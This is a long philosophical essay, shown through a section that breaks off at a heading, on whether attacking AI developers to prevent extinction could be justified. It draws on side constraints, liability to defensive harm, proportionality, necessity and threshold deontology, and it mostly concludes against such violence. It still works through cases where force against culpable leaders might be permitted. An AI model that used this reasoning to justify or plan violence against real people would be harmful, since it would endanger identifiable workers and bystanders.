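Families, guards and neighbours are in a different position from either kind of target. Even someone who blames developers for the danger has no claim against a developer's child or the people next door. An attacker who threatens a family to put pressure on one of its members uses them. If relatives or bystanders are hurt only because they are nearby, he doesn't use them, but he still endangers people who had no part in the dispute, as the doctors would by making the gas. Nozick also separates these situations. He calls innocent people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tank "innocent shields", and admits that he has no settled view on when a defender may injure them. If someone tortures an aggressor's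 child to make the parent stop, the child is not a shield, because the child isn't between the defender and the threat.

No single distinction accounts for every verdict, as Thomson showed by adding a loop of track to the switch case. The side track then curves back to the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one workman's body didn't stop it.

| Case | Does the plan need the victim? | Verdict |
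|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Wrong, according to nearly everyone |
| Footbridge | Yes | Wrong, according to most people |
| Switch | No | Permissible, according to most people |
| Hospital gas | No | Wrong, according to Foot and Thomson |
| Loop | Yes | Disputed; Thomson thought it permissible in 1985 |

Thomson doubted that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference, and concluded that a ban on using people can't be the whole explanation. Philosophers who base their theory on that ban reply that throwing the switch in the loop case is wrong. Neither view does much to justify an attack, which has the same troubling features as the cases at the top of the table and the gas case.

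### The argument as a whole

The constraint argument against attacking AI developers can now be set out in full:

1. People have a right not to be killed or injured, which they keep unless they waive it or lose it through their own conduct.
2. That right is a side constraint. Nobody may violate it for the sake of a good result, even if the result is that fewer people suffer the same violation.
3. An attack on AI developers would kill or injure people, or put them in serious danger.
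4. Those people have neither waived the right nor lost it.
5. The danger from AI is not an exception that lifts the constraint.
6. So the attack would be wrong, even if it reduced the risk of extinction.

The argument covers violence only in the narrow sense of injuring people. Property rights can also be side constraints, but they seem easier to override. Thomson imagines a bystander who must cross the lone workman's land without permission, or borrow his nail file, to throw the switch. She isn't certain that he may, but she defers to those who find it obvious, because the rights involved are minor. Destroying a building is much more serious than borrowing a nail file, though still a lesser wrong than killing someone.

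### The paradox of deontology

The most famous objection is to the second premise. Nozick himself asked why, if it matters so much that nobody violates these rights, the goal isn't to have as few violations as possible. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler wrote in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985) that there is "a distinct air of paradox" about typical deontological views. Suppose that five murders will take place unless you commit one. Five murders are surely worse than one, yet the constraint forbids you to commit the one that would prevent them. With AI the imbalance is far greater. A developer who recklessly brought about human extinction would violate the rights of eight billion people, yet the constraint would forbid killing him even if that would prevent it.

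One reply is that treating rights as a goal, so that we must minimise violations, leaves us at the mercy of bad people. Foot pointed out that if we had to minimise killings, a murderer who always kept his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two if we didn't. But this problem is less serious when nobody is trying to manipulate us, and AI developers aren't threatening to build superintelligence unless someone commits a murder.

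A deontologist might also take Nozick's point about separate persons further and reply that wrongs done to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains why few accept this. If wrongs don't add up, harms don't either, so five deaths are no worse than one and there is no reason to turn the trolley away from the five. By the same reasoning, human extinction would be no worse than a single death.

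The American philosopher Frances Kamm defends the constraint by appealing to the status it gives everyone. People are *inviolable* to the extent that others may not harm them even to prevent more harms of the same kind. If morality allowed us to kill one person to prevent five killings, all six would have a lower status, since anyone could become the one it was permissible to kill. This status depends on what morality permits, not on how many people are killed, so five people who are murdered because nobody would kill a sixth still have it, though they have been terribly wronged. On this account, a morality that permitted killing a developer to save humanity would make everyone it saved a little less inviolable.

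Critics doubt that this explains much. *The Coptown Case* (2015) denies that being inviolable gives a person more dignity than having her welfare counted along with everyone else's. A morality that required others to save us, even at great sacrifice, would also express a high regard for us, so Kamm needs to explain why protection from harm expresses more. The argument may also be circular. If inviolability is just the status of someone we may not sacrifice for the greater good, appealing to it restates the constraint without justifying it. And even if it would be good for us to have this status, that wouldn't show that we have it.

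The more common reply is that the duty not to kill is *agent-relative*, meaning that it concerns each person's own conduct. Parents have a duty to look after their own children, which is different from a duty to see that as many children as possible are looked after. Similarly, the duty not to kill is different from a duty to minimize the number of killings. Someone who refuses to commit one murder to prevent five has therefore done what her duty requires. This removes the apparent contradiction, but critics find the concern with one's own conduct unattractive. The *Deontological Ethics* article says that it has "a narcissistic flavor", because it seems to let people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world becomes much worse. This objection can seem especially strong when the alternative is that everyone dies.

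The agent-relative reply also faces a problem about timing. In one of Thomson's variations, the surgeon's five patients need organs because he poisoned them to inherit their money, which he now regrets. If he leaves the young man alone, he will have committed five murders, and if he operates, only one. If his duty were to minimize the number of murders he *himself* commits, he should operate, yet Thomson is sure that he must not. The duty must therefore concern what he does now, and Thomson asks why the present should matter so much. Similarly, a former AI researcher who believed that her past work was about to kill people might be obliged to do more than others to prevent it, but her guilt wouldn't entitle her to kill an uninvolved person.

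The defence of side constraints is therefore incomplete. But anyone who rejects them because of the paradox also faces a problem, since the same reasoning appears to permit what the surgeon and the judge do. We can reasonably be more confident that the surgeon must not operate than we are in any theory of why. We can be similarly confident that it is wrong to attack families, guards and neighbours, who are as uninvolved as the young man in the clinic, but less so about attacks on the developers themselves.

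The surgeon's victim has done nothing to endanger the five patients, and the man on the footbridge didn't set the trolley rolling. Foot noted that it may matter whether the person who would suffer is uninvolved in the danger or is the source of it. Nozick's constraint on aggression explicitly allows force in defence against someone who poses a threat. If a man is wrongfully trying to kill you, you don't have to let him, despite his right to life. The constraint protects AI developers from attack only if they haven't forfeited that protection through their own conduct, and cases about innocent bystanders can't settle whether they have.

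## Are AI developers liable to force in self-defence?

The strongest argument for force is that side constraints exist but don't protect AI developers, because the developers are the source of the danger. On this view, using force against them would not violate their rights, just as shooting a gunman who is about to murder your family would not violate his.

Philosophers call a person *liable to defensive harm* if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed in order to avert a threat. The theory was developed using cases of muggers, soldiers and careless drivers, and no published paper appears to apply it to people who build AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a related question, whether a company may destroy a dangerous AI system in self-defence, and argues that the company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it knowingly created.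 Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, applies the theory to environmental sabotage and argues that there is a reason to destroy property when doing so is an effective and proportionate defence of others, though other considerations may outweigh it. The conclusions about AI developers below therefore extend the theory, and the philosophers who developed it have not endorsed them.

### A lost right and an overridden one

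The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes liability to force from a *lesser-evil* justification for using it. People usually give a lesser-evil justification for turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards a workman on a side track. The workman still has his right not to be killed, but the bystander overrides it to save the five. Because he keeps that right, the good achieved has to be much greater than the harm, somebody owes compensation for his death, and some philosophers think he may fight back. To illustrate liability, the entry describes a man who is trying to kill his neighbour out of envy, where the neighbour can survive only by killing him. Killing the attacker saves one life and takes one, so it can't be justified as the lesser evil. It is justified because the attacker has no right against being killed in these circumstances,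 which also means that he is owed no compensation and may not fight back.

Liability also differs from desert. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) points out in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to suffer, others have a reason to harm him even when nobody is in danger. Liability gives no such reason, so an attack meant to punish developers isn't self-defence, however reckless they have been.

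### Is the threat unjust?

A threat is unjust if it would harm people who have neither consented to the harm nor become liable to it. If AI were about to kill everyone, nearly all of its victims would fit that description. But McMahan adds that a person is liable only if she acts without objective justification. He imagines a pilot in a just war who bombs a military site, knowing that the blast will kill civilians across the border in a neutral country. If the target matters enough, the pilot is justified and keeps his right to life. McMahan thinks the civilians may still shoot him down to save themselves, he may fire on them first, and outsiders must not help either side. Extinction would threaten everyone, so there would be no outsiders. People might therefore be permitted to resist even a justified developer, but she would be entitled to defend herself.

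Developers might defend their work by pointing to the diseases that AI could cure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that no such goal could justify the work if the unintended result were human extinction. That is hard to dispute when developers know what the result will be. A developer has a better defence if she thinks that somebody will build superintelligence regardless and that a careful builder makes disaster less likely, because her work reduces the threat if she is right.

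If a developer is wrong about the effects of her work, it may be justified given her evidence but not given the facts. Philosophers call the first kind of justification *evidence-relative* and the second *fact-relative*, and most of the debate about liability concerns the second. An attacker therefore has to be right, not just sincere, about AI and about what this developer's work contributes.

### Three accounts of who is liable

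Even if a project unjustly threatens everyone, the people who work on it haven't necessarily lost any rights. Philosophers disagree about how a person must be connected to a threat to become liable to force.

On Thomson's *causal* account, a person is liable to defensive force if she will otherwise violate someone's right not to be killed, even if she has no choice. For example, if the wind blows a woman down a well and she will crush a trapped man unless he destroys her with a ray gun, Thomson thinks he may do so, although she is as innocent as he is. Critics reply that if the woman would violate the man's rights by falling on him, a falling stone would too.

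Kimberly Ferzan defends the *culpability* account, under which a person is liable only if she is to blame for the threat. Under this account, the woman in the well is not liable, and neither is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian.

McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend a *responsibility* account that falls between these two. If someone of sound mind, in control of her actions, knowingly puts other people at risk and somebody then has to suffer, they think it fairer that she should. On their account, the careful driver is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk to others. A man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because phone calls don't normally endanger people.

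Many philosophers find it harsh that someone could forfeit her life for driving carefully. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that we can't fairly make people bear the consequences of a risky choice unless they knew those consequences and had decent alternatives in a just society. She suspects that liability is based on culpability. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, objects to the comparison with gambling because a gambler in a casino knows what he stands to lose, whereas a driver knows that she might hit someone but not that she would thereby forfeit her right to life. An engineer who accepts a job at an AI company is in much the same position as the driver.

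Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, calls such people *minimally responsible threateners*, meaning people who knowingly impose a real risk on others in the justified but mistaken belief that doing so is permissible. In his main example, a serial killer is on the loose, and his innocent twin, unaware of this, knocks on a stranger's door to ask for directions. The resident shoots, reasonably believing that she is defending her life. Bazargan holds that she is responsible for the wrong but not to blame for it, and that this responsibility makes her liable to some harm short of death.

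An engineer who reasonably but mistakenly believes her work is safe resembles the resident. So does an attacker who reasonably but mistakenly believes her work will kill everyone. He threatens an innocent person, so the same theory of defensive force that would permit his attack if he were right permits her to defend herself against him. If his reasons were poor, he is also culpable.

Unlike the man with the wired phone, the heads of the leading companies can't claim ignorance of the risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* cites their signatures on the 2023 statement about extinction as evidence that they recognise it. But recognising a risk doesn't make someone culpable for it. An executive who hid alarming test results to keep to a launch date would be culpable, whereas one who reasonably but wrongly believes that her company is lowering the danger is at most responsible.

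### Proportionality when the harm is extinction

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted. You may not kill someone to prevent a slap, even if that is the only way to prevent it. You may do more harm to a culpable attacker than he threatens to do to you, but a far greater good is needed to justify harming a bystander. If the harm averted is the death of everyone, any harm may seem proportionate.

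In Bazargan's theory, a person's liability increases with the harm she threatens. He multiplies that harm by her degree of responsibility, and holds that she is liable to no more than someone fully responsible for a harm of the resulting size. A careful driver who is 5% responsible for a threatened death is therefore liable only to what a fully culpable person would be liable to for a harm 5% as bad. Bazargan's example of such a harm is a broken wrist, which nobody may kill to prevent. A woman who transports volatile materials with every reasonable precaution is also 5% responsible if they explode. But if the explosion threatens 20 people, she is liable to as much as someone fully responsible for one death (0.05 × 20 = 1). Bazargan accepts that she is liable to lethal force.

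The formula has much more extreme implications when the harm is extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people contribute equally to a project that will kill eight billion, and that each is 5% responsible for her share of the harm.

- Each share is 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 deaths.
- Her liability matches full responsibility for 0.05 × 800,000 = 40,000 deaths.

That would make all staff liable to lethal force, including payroll staff. If the responsibility were instead spread over a billion customers, each one's share would be eight deaths, and 5% of that is 0.4 of a death, which is far worse than a broken wrist. For a customer who had read the warnings and was 12.5% responsible, the figure would be one whole death.

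Nobody thinks that subscribing to a chatbot makes a person liable to be killed. One suspect step in the calculation is how it combines deaths. Bazargan simply adds them up, but allows that another method may be better. Another suspect step is assuming that any contribution counts, however small. McMahan and Cécile Fabre hold that civilians' contributions to an unjust war are usually too slight to make them liable to lethal force. If they are right, a small enough contribution can't make someone liable to death just because the catastrophe is large.

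Making only a small contribution to a threat doesn't always protect someone from liability, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who is drowning his victim in a bath and offers a $20 reward for help. Each of 110 helpers pours in a litre of water, when 100 litres would be enough. No single litre makes a difference, yet it is plausibly permissible for the victim to kill one helper if he can't otherwise escape. Bazargan explains such cases by complicity, the idea that people who work together towards a shared goal are each responsible for what the others do. A lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery may therefore still be liable when his gang threatens to kill a witness.

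Someone who joins an AI company joins a lawful business that aims to make useful software. Even if the business turns out to be dangerous, that person has not agreed to help with a murder, as the people round the bath did, or to take part in a crime, as the lookout did. An attacker might still call the company a conspiracy of the same kind, and the comparison is stronger for the few people who direct the project and understand the danger.

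### From a gunman to a customer

The table applies each account to five people, on the assumption that the project would cause a catastrophe and that harming the person would help prevent it. Both assumptions are very generous to the argument for force.

| Person | Culpability account | Responsibility account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman about to shoot a family | Liable | Liable | Liable |
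| A driver who knowingly speeds through a crowd for fun | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| One engineer among thousands on a project that may be disastrous | Liable only if she is to blame for taking part | Liable to some harm if she could foresee the danger; whether to death is disputed | Liable if her work is a cause of the deaths, whatever she knew |
| An employee who joined to make the project safer | Not liable if her belief was reasonable | Not liable if she lowers the danger; perhaps slightly liable if she adds to it | Liable only if her work in fact adds to the danger |
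| A paying customer | Not liable in ordinary cases | Liable to some harm unless small contributions don't count | Liable unless small contributions don't count |

Campaigners who call AI companies reckless usually have in mind a speeding driver, who knows that her driving may kill and has no good reason to speed. The comparison fits a developer who privately thinks the danger is grave and continues for money or fame, but not one who sincerely disputes the danger, unless her doubts are negligent. An attacker can't tell which kind of developer he is facing.

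The *engineer* doesn't kill anyone directly, but that alone doesn't exempt her from liability. Suppose one person makes arrows, another dips them in poison and a third shoots them at a victim. The first two seem as liable as the archer. McMahan thinks that if an official's dishonest legal arguments allow a government to torture suspects, an innocent prisoner may harm the official to prevent her own torture, even though someone else would carry it out. By contrast, a murderer's mother isn't liable for having given birth to him, although he would never have killed anyone otherwise. The engineer's case falls somewhere between these. Her work is meant for the project, as the arrows are meant for the archer, but managers and governments still have to decide whether to build and release what she helped to design. McMahan also thinks that when several people share responsibility for a threat and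 the harm of stopping it can't be divided among them, the most responsible person should bear it. This suggests that the harm should fall on whoever gives the orders rather than on the engineer.

An employee who joined to improve safety resembles an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident. McMahan doubts that the driver's good purpose exempts her from liability to defensive force, since the ambulance will still kill a pedestrian. Bazargan thinks it does, because we all benefit from ambulances and can be taken to accept their risks. Few people have accepted a risk of extinction in that way, so his defence applies poorly to AI. The safety employee has a better defence if her work succeeds, because she is then reducing the threat and an attack on her would remove a safeguard.

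Wide liability becomes absurd once it includes the *customer*. If paying for a product is enough to make someone liable, owning shares in the company through a pension fund may be enough too. Some philosophers think that even failing to prevent harm can make a person liable. In one of their examples, a woman won't pull a drowning man out of a river because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet, and they think he may drag himself to safety even if doing so means she loses a finger. By that reasoning, citizens who could easily have campaigned against dangerous AI but didn't might also be liable. The argument for force began by separating the people who pose the threat from the innocent people they endanger, but if most of humanity is liable, few of the people endangered are innocent.

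Limiting liability to culpable people avoids this result. It also leaves an attacker with few possible targets, and to identify them he would have to know what they believe and why.

### Imminence

The law of self-defence generally requires that an attack be imminent, as when a gunman is about to fire. A developer asleep at home is not about to kill anyone. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many decisions lie between today's research and a catastrophe, including the developer's own decision about whether to go back to work.

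Some philosophers deny that this delay matters in itself. Vallentyne (2022), in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, holds that lethal defence can be permissible against a distant and unlikely attack if the harm would be great enough. He weighs each possible harm by its probability, so a 1% chance of eight billion deaths would count as 80 million deaths, more than enough to make lethal force proportionate. Michael Huemer (2020), writing about nuclear war, warns that a danger to the whole species may look improbable in advance and be too late to stop by the time it looks imminent. Societies already use force against distant dangers. *Moral Liability to Crime-Preventing Neurointervention* discusses imprisoning a sex offender for years to protect children whom nobody can yet identify.

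If these arguments are sound, imminence is not a basic moral requirement, but it still matters as evidence. When a gunman is about to fire, his intention is clear and the victim has no time to try anything else. When the danger is years away, the developer may change her mind, other means may work, and other people can check the defender's reasoning. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) takes up the philosopher David Rodin's point that self-defence is morally risky because defenders judge their own case in haste and with incomplete information. It is better to wait where a court can put the loss right afterwards, but no court could compensate anyone for extinction. Still, unlike a victim facing a gun, someone who plans an attack over several months has time to submit his evidence to others first.

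McMahan leaves open whether someone who intends to kill an innocent person later is already liable to defensive force, and whether it matters that he has begun to prepare. AI developers are an even harder case because they don't intend to kill anyone. Vallentyne rejects the requirement that a threat be imminent, but he very much doubts that targeted killing is permissible in practice, because he thinks the ban on harming innocent bystanders is nearly absolute.

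### Necessity

Force is necessary only if no less harmful means would avert the threat. Vallentyne points out that force needn't literally be a last resort. A defender doesn't have to try every alternative first, but must compare what each option would do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, if killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, killing him may count as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him may not be necessary.

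The alternatives to attacking AI developers include legislation, treaties, strikes and lawsuits. Noema, for example, proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that reveals a larger danger, courts should make its developer pay for having created the uninsurable risk. Even if such measures are unlikely to work, that doesn't make violence necessary. If lawful action has a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe and an attack has a 0.1% chance, the attack does more harm and is less likely to succeed. It may also make lawful action less likely to work, because critics could use it to dismiss every argument for safety, as *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* suggests.

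An attacker might object that he has no power to make treaties. Necessity does cover only the means a defender actually has, so someone who doesn't know karate needn't defend himself with it. But the right comparison is then between what one person can add to a lawful campaign and what he can achieve by violence. Both effects are likely to be tiny, and a tiny chance of success is a poor reason to choose the option that injures someone.

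### Harm that would not avert the threat

Suppose a poisoner has given his victim a lethal dose for which there is no antidote. Killing the poisoner would save nobody, and philosophers disagree about whether he is still liable to defensive harm.

*Internalists*, including McMahan, say that a poisoner isn't liable to be killed if killing him wouldn't save his victim, because a person can be liable only to harm that is necessary to avert a threat. *Externalists* say that he is liable anyway, because liability depends on what someone has done. Helen Frowe defends a position between the two, in which the harm must be a means of averting the threat but needn't be the mildest one available. She would say that the poisoner is not liable, but that a gunman is, even if his victim could have escaped by parachute. Jonathan Quong argues that even guilty attackers keep a humanitarian right against serious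 harm that others could easily avoid inflicting.

The dispute matters for AI because many of the people involved are replaceable. If a company would soon fill an engineer's post, or a rival would finish the work, harming her wouldn't avert the threat any more than killing the poisoner would. Internalists and Frowe would then conclude that she is not liable, even if she is to blame for taking part. She would keep her right not to be harmed, so an attack would wrong her. An externalist could say that she had lost that right, but would agree that the attack is impermissible, because externalists treat necessity as a separate requirement.

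An attacker could reply that he doesn't need to remove an irreplaceable person if he can frighten the others into stopping. Christie describes six riflemen about to execute an innocent prisoner. Only two have real bullets, and none of them knows which, but the prisoner has a hidden gun, and harming any one of them would scare off the rest. Christie argues that even a rifleman without real bullets can be liable. If so, a replaceable engineer might be liable when an attack on her would make the others stop. In the story the riflemen are certain to run, but whether AI companies would abandon their work is a question of fact. Intimidation also uses its victim as a means, which some philosophers think makes harming even a liable person harder to justify.

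Some chance of success is also not enough by itself, because Vallentyne's principle allows defensive harm only if it lowers the expected harm compared with doing nothing.

### If doom is nearly certain

Suppose the present course of AI development will almost certainly kill everyone. The threat is then unjust, its distance in time matters less, and proportionality no longer rules out force against a leader who knowingly continues. Almost every philosopher who isn't a pacifist would permit force against one such person if she were about to press a button that would kill everyone and there were no other way to stop her. AI development instead involves thousands of people in competing companies and several countries, so even if the danger is nearly certain, it doesn't follow that harming any of them would avert it.

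Someone might accept that force can't avert the harm from AI and still claim a right to resist. The philosopher Daniel Statman imagines a man surrounded by killers. He could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets, but the others will certainly kill him. Many people think he may shoot, and Statman explains this by arguing that he is defending his honour. This is probably the best precedent for violence that can't prevent the harm, but it covers a victim fighting people who are deliberately murdering him. An engineer who believes she is doing useful or even protective work isn't attacking anyone's honour.

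An attacker also can't assume that he acts for humanity. Several philosophers hold that nobody may defend a competent person who refuses to be defended, and many of the people he claims to protect, including many who share his fear, have publicly rejected violence. One proposal is to exclude the benefit to everyone who refuses when judging whether an attack is proportionate. With eight billion lives at stake, the benefit to everyone else might still be enough to make it proportionate, but the refusals would undermine his claim to represent the people who refused.

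Philosophers would still disagree about whether the honestly mistaken engineer is liable, even in an imaginary case where stopping her would save everyone. On McMahan's account she could be liable to lethal force, while on Ferzan's she would not be liable at all. On Bazargan's she would be liable to only part of the harm. To justify the rest, a defender would have to show that killing her was the lesser evil, and would owe her estate compensation, because she would have died with her right to life intact. Lang, in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, thinks philosophers rely too much on liability to explain why defence is permissible.

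## Can the threat of extinction override a moral constraint?

Suppose an AI engineer has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed. Someone who wants to kill her to save humanity can then argue only that her right is overridden when everyone would otherwise die. Absolutists reply that the right can never be overridden, while threshold deontologists think it can be once the harm averted is great enough. Nozick, who gave the best-known account of side constraints, left the question open.

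### Absolutism

*Absolutism* is the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the Latin saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "do justice though the world perish", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the absolutist view after him. In his own German paraphrase, only the world's rogues perish, so he may not have meant that justice should be done even if everyone dies.

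The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe was blunter, writing in a 1958 passage quoted by the Catholic Herald that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person executed "shows a corrupt mind". On her view, a decent person doesn't ask how many lives would justify a murder. In the encyclopedia's entry on deontology, the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore attribute her remark to impatience with the question. They have a point, because her remark doesn't give someone who sincerely asks it any reason to answer no.

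Absolutists think that nobody may commit murder, even to prevent extinction, but they can still think that extinction is worse than a murder. Their ban on killing innocent people leaves open almost every other way of preventing extinction, and it doesn't protect anyone who is liable to defensive force.

Critics test absolutism against catastrophes, such as the standard example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many philosophers conclude that any theory that forbids the torture must be mistaken. Bernard Williams, a British critic of systematic moral theories, thought that morality does not apply to such horrors, and that people facing them do what they have to do. Alexander and Moore object that morality would then give no guidance just when people most need it.

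### Threshold deontology

Moore's own answer is *threshold deontology*, the view that constraints hold until the harm to be averted is great enough. Alexander (2000) describes this view in *Deontology at the Threshold* in order to attack it. Threshold deontologists agree with absolutists that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but they think the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough people are in danger.

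The threshold for overriding a moral constraint may be fixed, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. If it rises, it would take a greater danger to justify killing the people in a building than to justify breaking into it. Either way, the death of eight billion people would exceed any threshold that philosophers have seriously discussed. A threshold deontologist therefore can't reject violence against AI developers by arguing that too little is at stake.

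In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) reads Nozick as an absolutist about rights against coercion, and most of what Nozick wrote about side constraints supports that reading. But Nozick's footnote about "catastrophic moral horror" leaves open whether those constraints still hold when violating them would prevent a disaster on the scale of extinction, so neither absolutists nor their opponents can claim his support on AI.

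### Supreme emergency

The best-known account of when a moral constraint can be overridden comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer considers Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it faced defeat by the Nazis. Deliberately killing civilians is among the plainest violations of the rules of war. Walzer argues, with some hesitation, that Britain was at first justified because it faced a *supreme emergency*, a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thought that this emergency had passed well before the bombing peaked.

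Later writers have specified how narrow the exemption is. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* limits it to a state that is the victim of aggression and about to lose the war, with catastrophic results such as widespread violations of basic human rights. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, adds that the attacks must be necessary to avoid the defeat. Critics say that Walzer can't consistently allow this while condemning terrorism by groups without a state. Lund replies that the exemption reflects the special value Walzer places on political communities.

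If the warnings about AI are right, the danger is extreme enough for Walzer's exemption, which also requires the danger to be imminent. Whether it is imminent depends on how close superintelligence is and how many chances to stop it remain. Walzer also gave the exemption to communities acting through their governments, not to private attackers. An attacker might answer that extinction would destroy every political community at once, so the reason for the exemption applies with greater force. Although that explains why communities might take extreme measures, it doesn't explain why one of their members may take those measures without them.

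Wider access to the exemption would also help people the attacker opposes. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* whether a nation's enemies could invoke the same idea. Suppose a developer believes only her system can stop a rival's system from killing everyone. She could claim a supreme emergency against campaigners who obstruct her. If sincere belief in a catastrophe is enough, the exemption may permit her and the attacker to kill each other's allies.

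Some philosophers reject the exemption even for states. Primoratz contrasts Walzer's position with the absolutist view that nothing overrides the protection of civilians in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that political leaders always have morally better alternatives, which are often more effective too. If he is right, the constraint never conflicts with survival in practice. But leaders have rarely faced this choice, so "always" is a bold claim, and it doesn't apply to a hypothetical case in which no alternative exists.

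### Where is the line?

Opponents of threshold deontology ask why the threshold should fall at any particular number. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who have kidnapped one man and will kill him unless you murder somebody else. Most threshold deontologists would say that you must refuse. The terrorists then hijack a plane with 400 people aboard and make the same demand, and Ellis supposes that it is now permissible to agree. The threshold must then lie somewhere between one and 400, and a threshold deontologist who puts it at 27 should be able to explain why saving 26 people isn't enough to justify the murder.

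One common reply is that a wise person can judge such cases without a formula. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement needs a basis. He contrasts these cases with speeding to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how urgent the journey must be, but they know what to weigh, because the speed limit and the journey both serve to protect life. For a deontologist, though, the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its effects, and Ellis doubts that anything could show how many deaths must be at stake to outweigh that wrong.

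A threshold also produces odd results in cases close to it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are about to die. Killing one innocent person would save them, but the constraint forbids it. Alexander points out that a rescuer could then drag one more person into the danger, which would apparently make the killing permissible because 1,000 people would be at risk. The rescuer could then kill the victim and save everyone else.

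A fixed threshold creates a problem if only results matter once it is reached. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, killing 999 people to save 1,000 would be permissible, although killing one person to save 999 would not. A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong avoids this particular result, since it would take a much greater danger to justify killing 999 people.

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies to Alexander that the threshold isn't an arbitrary addition to deontology. The more stringent duty takes priority both above and below the threshold, so no separate principle has to take effect at a special number. The duty not to kill outweighs the duty to save two people but may be outweighed by the duty to save a million. But the reply needs an independent account of what makes one duty more stringent than another, as Moore accepts. If stringency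 depends only on the number of lives, the theory starts to look like a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the wrongs an agent commits herself.

According to Ellis, the most popular response is to deny that there is an exact number. Murder might shade from wrong to permissible as orange shades into red, with no exact point of change. This removes the sudden jump between 26 and 27, but it doesn't explain why the blurred region lies around 27 rather than a million.

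Absolutists and consequentialists can both use these objections to argue that thresholds are unstable. The objections are less decisive in the case of extinction, because someone can be unsure whether a threshold lies at 900 lives or 2,000 and still be sure that eight billion exceeds it.

### When nobody knows whether an act breaks the constraint

The examples so far assume that people know what their acts will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that principles built on such examples are hard to apply to risk. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, it isn't obvious what to say about an act that might kill one.

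*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raised the problem with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. He may intend to kill them, or he may not know that anyone is below. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent has to say how sure the rescuers must be that he is guilty before they shoot him.

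Huemer argues that if any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the same reasoning would forbid almost everything, since almost any act has some tiny chance of being the forbidden kind. Courts could never punish anyone, because no verdict is certain. If the ban applies only when innocence is certain, it hardly ever applies. The natural compromise is to set a limit, so that the rescuers may shoot only if the chance that their target is innocent is below, say, 10%.

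That compromise produces a paradox. Suppose two skiers threaten two separate groups, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits the rescuers to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.92 × 0.92), or about 15%, which exceeds the limit, so the rule forbids shooting both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 8% risk, but nobody bears the combined 15% risk, so the rescuers may shoot both. This answer works well for someone who bases constraints on the separateness of persons, but less well for someone who thinks they concern the agent's own conduct, because the rescuers run a 15% risk of killing an innocent person.

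In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) tries to show that the limit needn't be arbitrary. He imagines having tickets to a big game and vaguely remembering a promise to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he promised. Painting gives him a 50% chance of the best result, which for an absolutist is keeping a binding promise, and no chance of the worst, which is breaking one. Going to the game gives him a 50% chance of the worst result and no chance of the best. Whatever standard he sets for an acceptable outcome, painting is at least as likely to meet it. Tarsney concludes that when one option is certainly permissible, people shouldn't choose another that is at least 50% likely to be forbidden. He admits that his treatment of paradoxes like the two-skier case is imperfect.

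Tarsney's rule also covers doubts about morality itself. An attacker may be unsure whether McMahan or Ferzan is right about liability, as well as what a particular engineer knows. If refraining is permissible, and the attacker's combined doubts make it at least as likely as not that the engineer keeps her right to life, the rule forbids attacking her. Given how much philosophers disagree about the case of an ordinary engineer, most attackers could not honestly conclude that the rule permits attacking one.

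*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses another solution for absolutists, which is to ignore sufficiently small chances. People could then run ordinary errands without worrying that they might kill someone. But anyone who ignores tiny chances of doing wrong should, by the same principle, ignore tiny chances of saving the world.

### When nobody knows whether an act would avert the catastrophe

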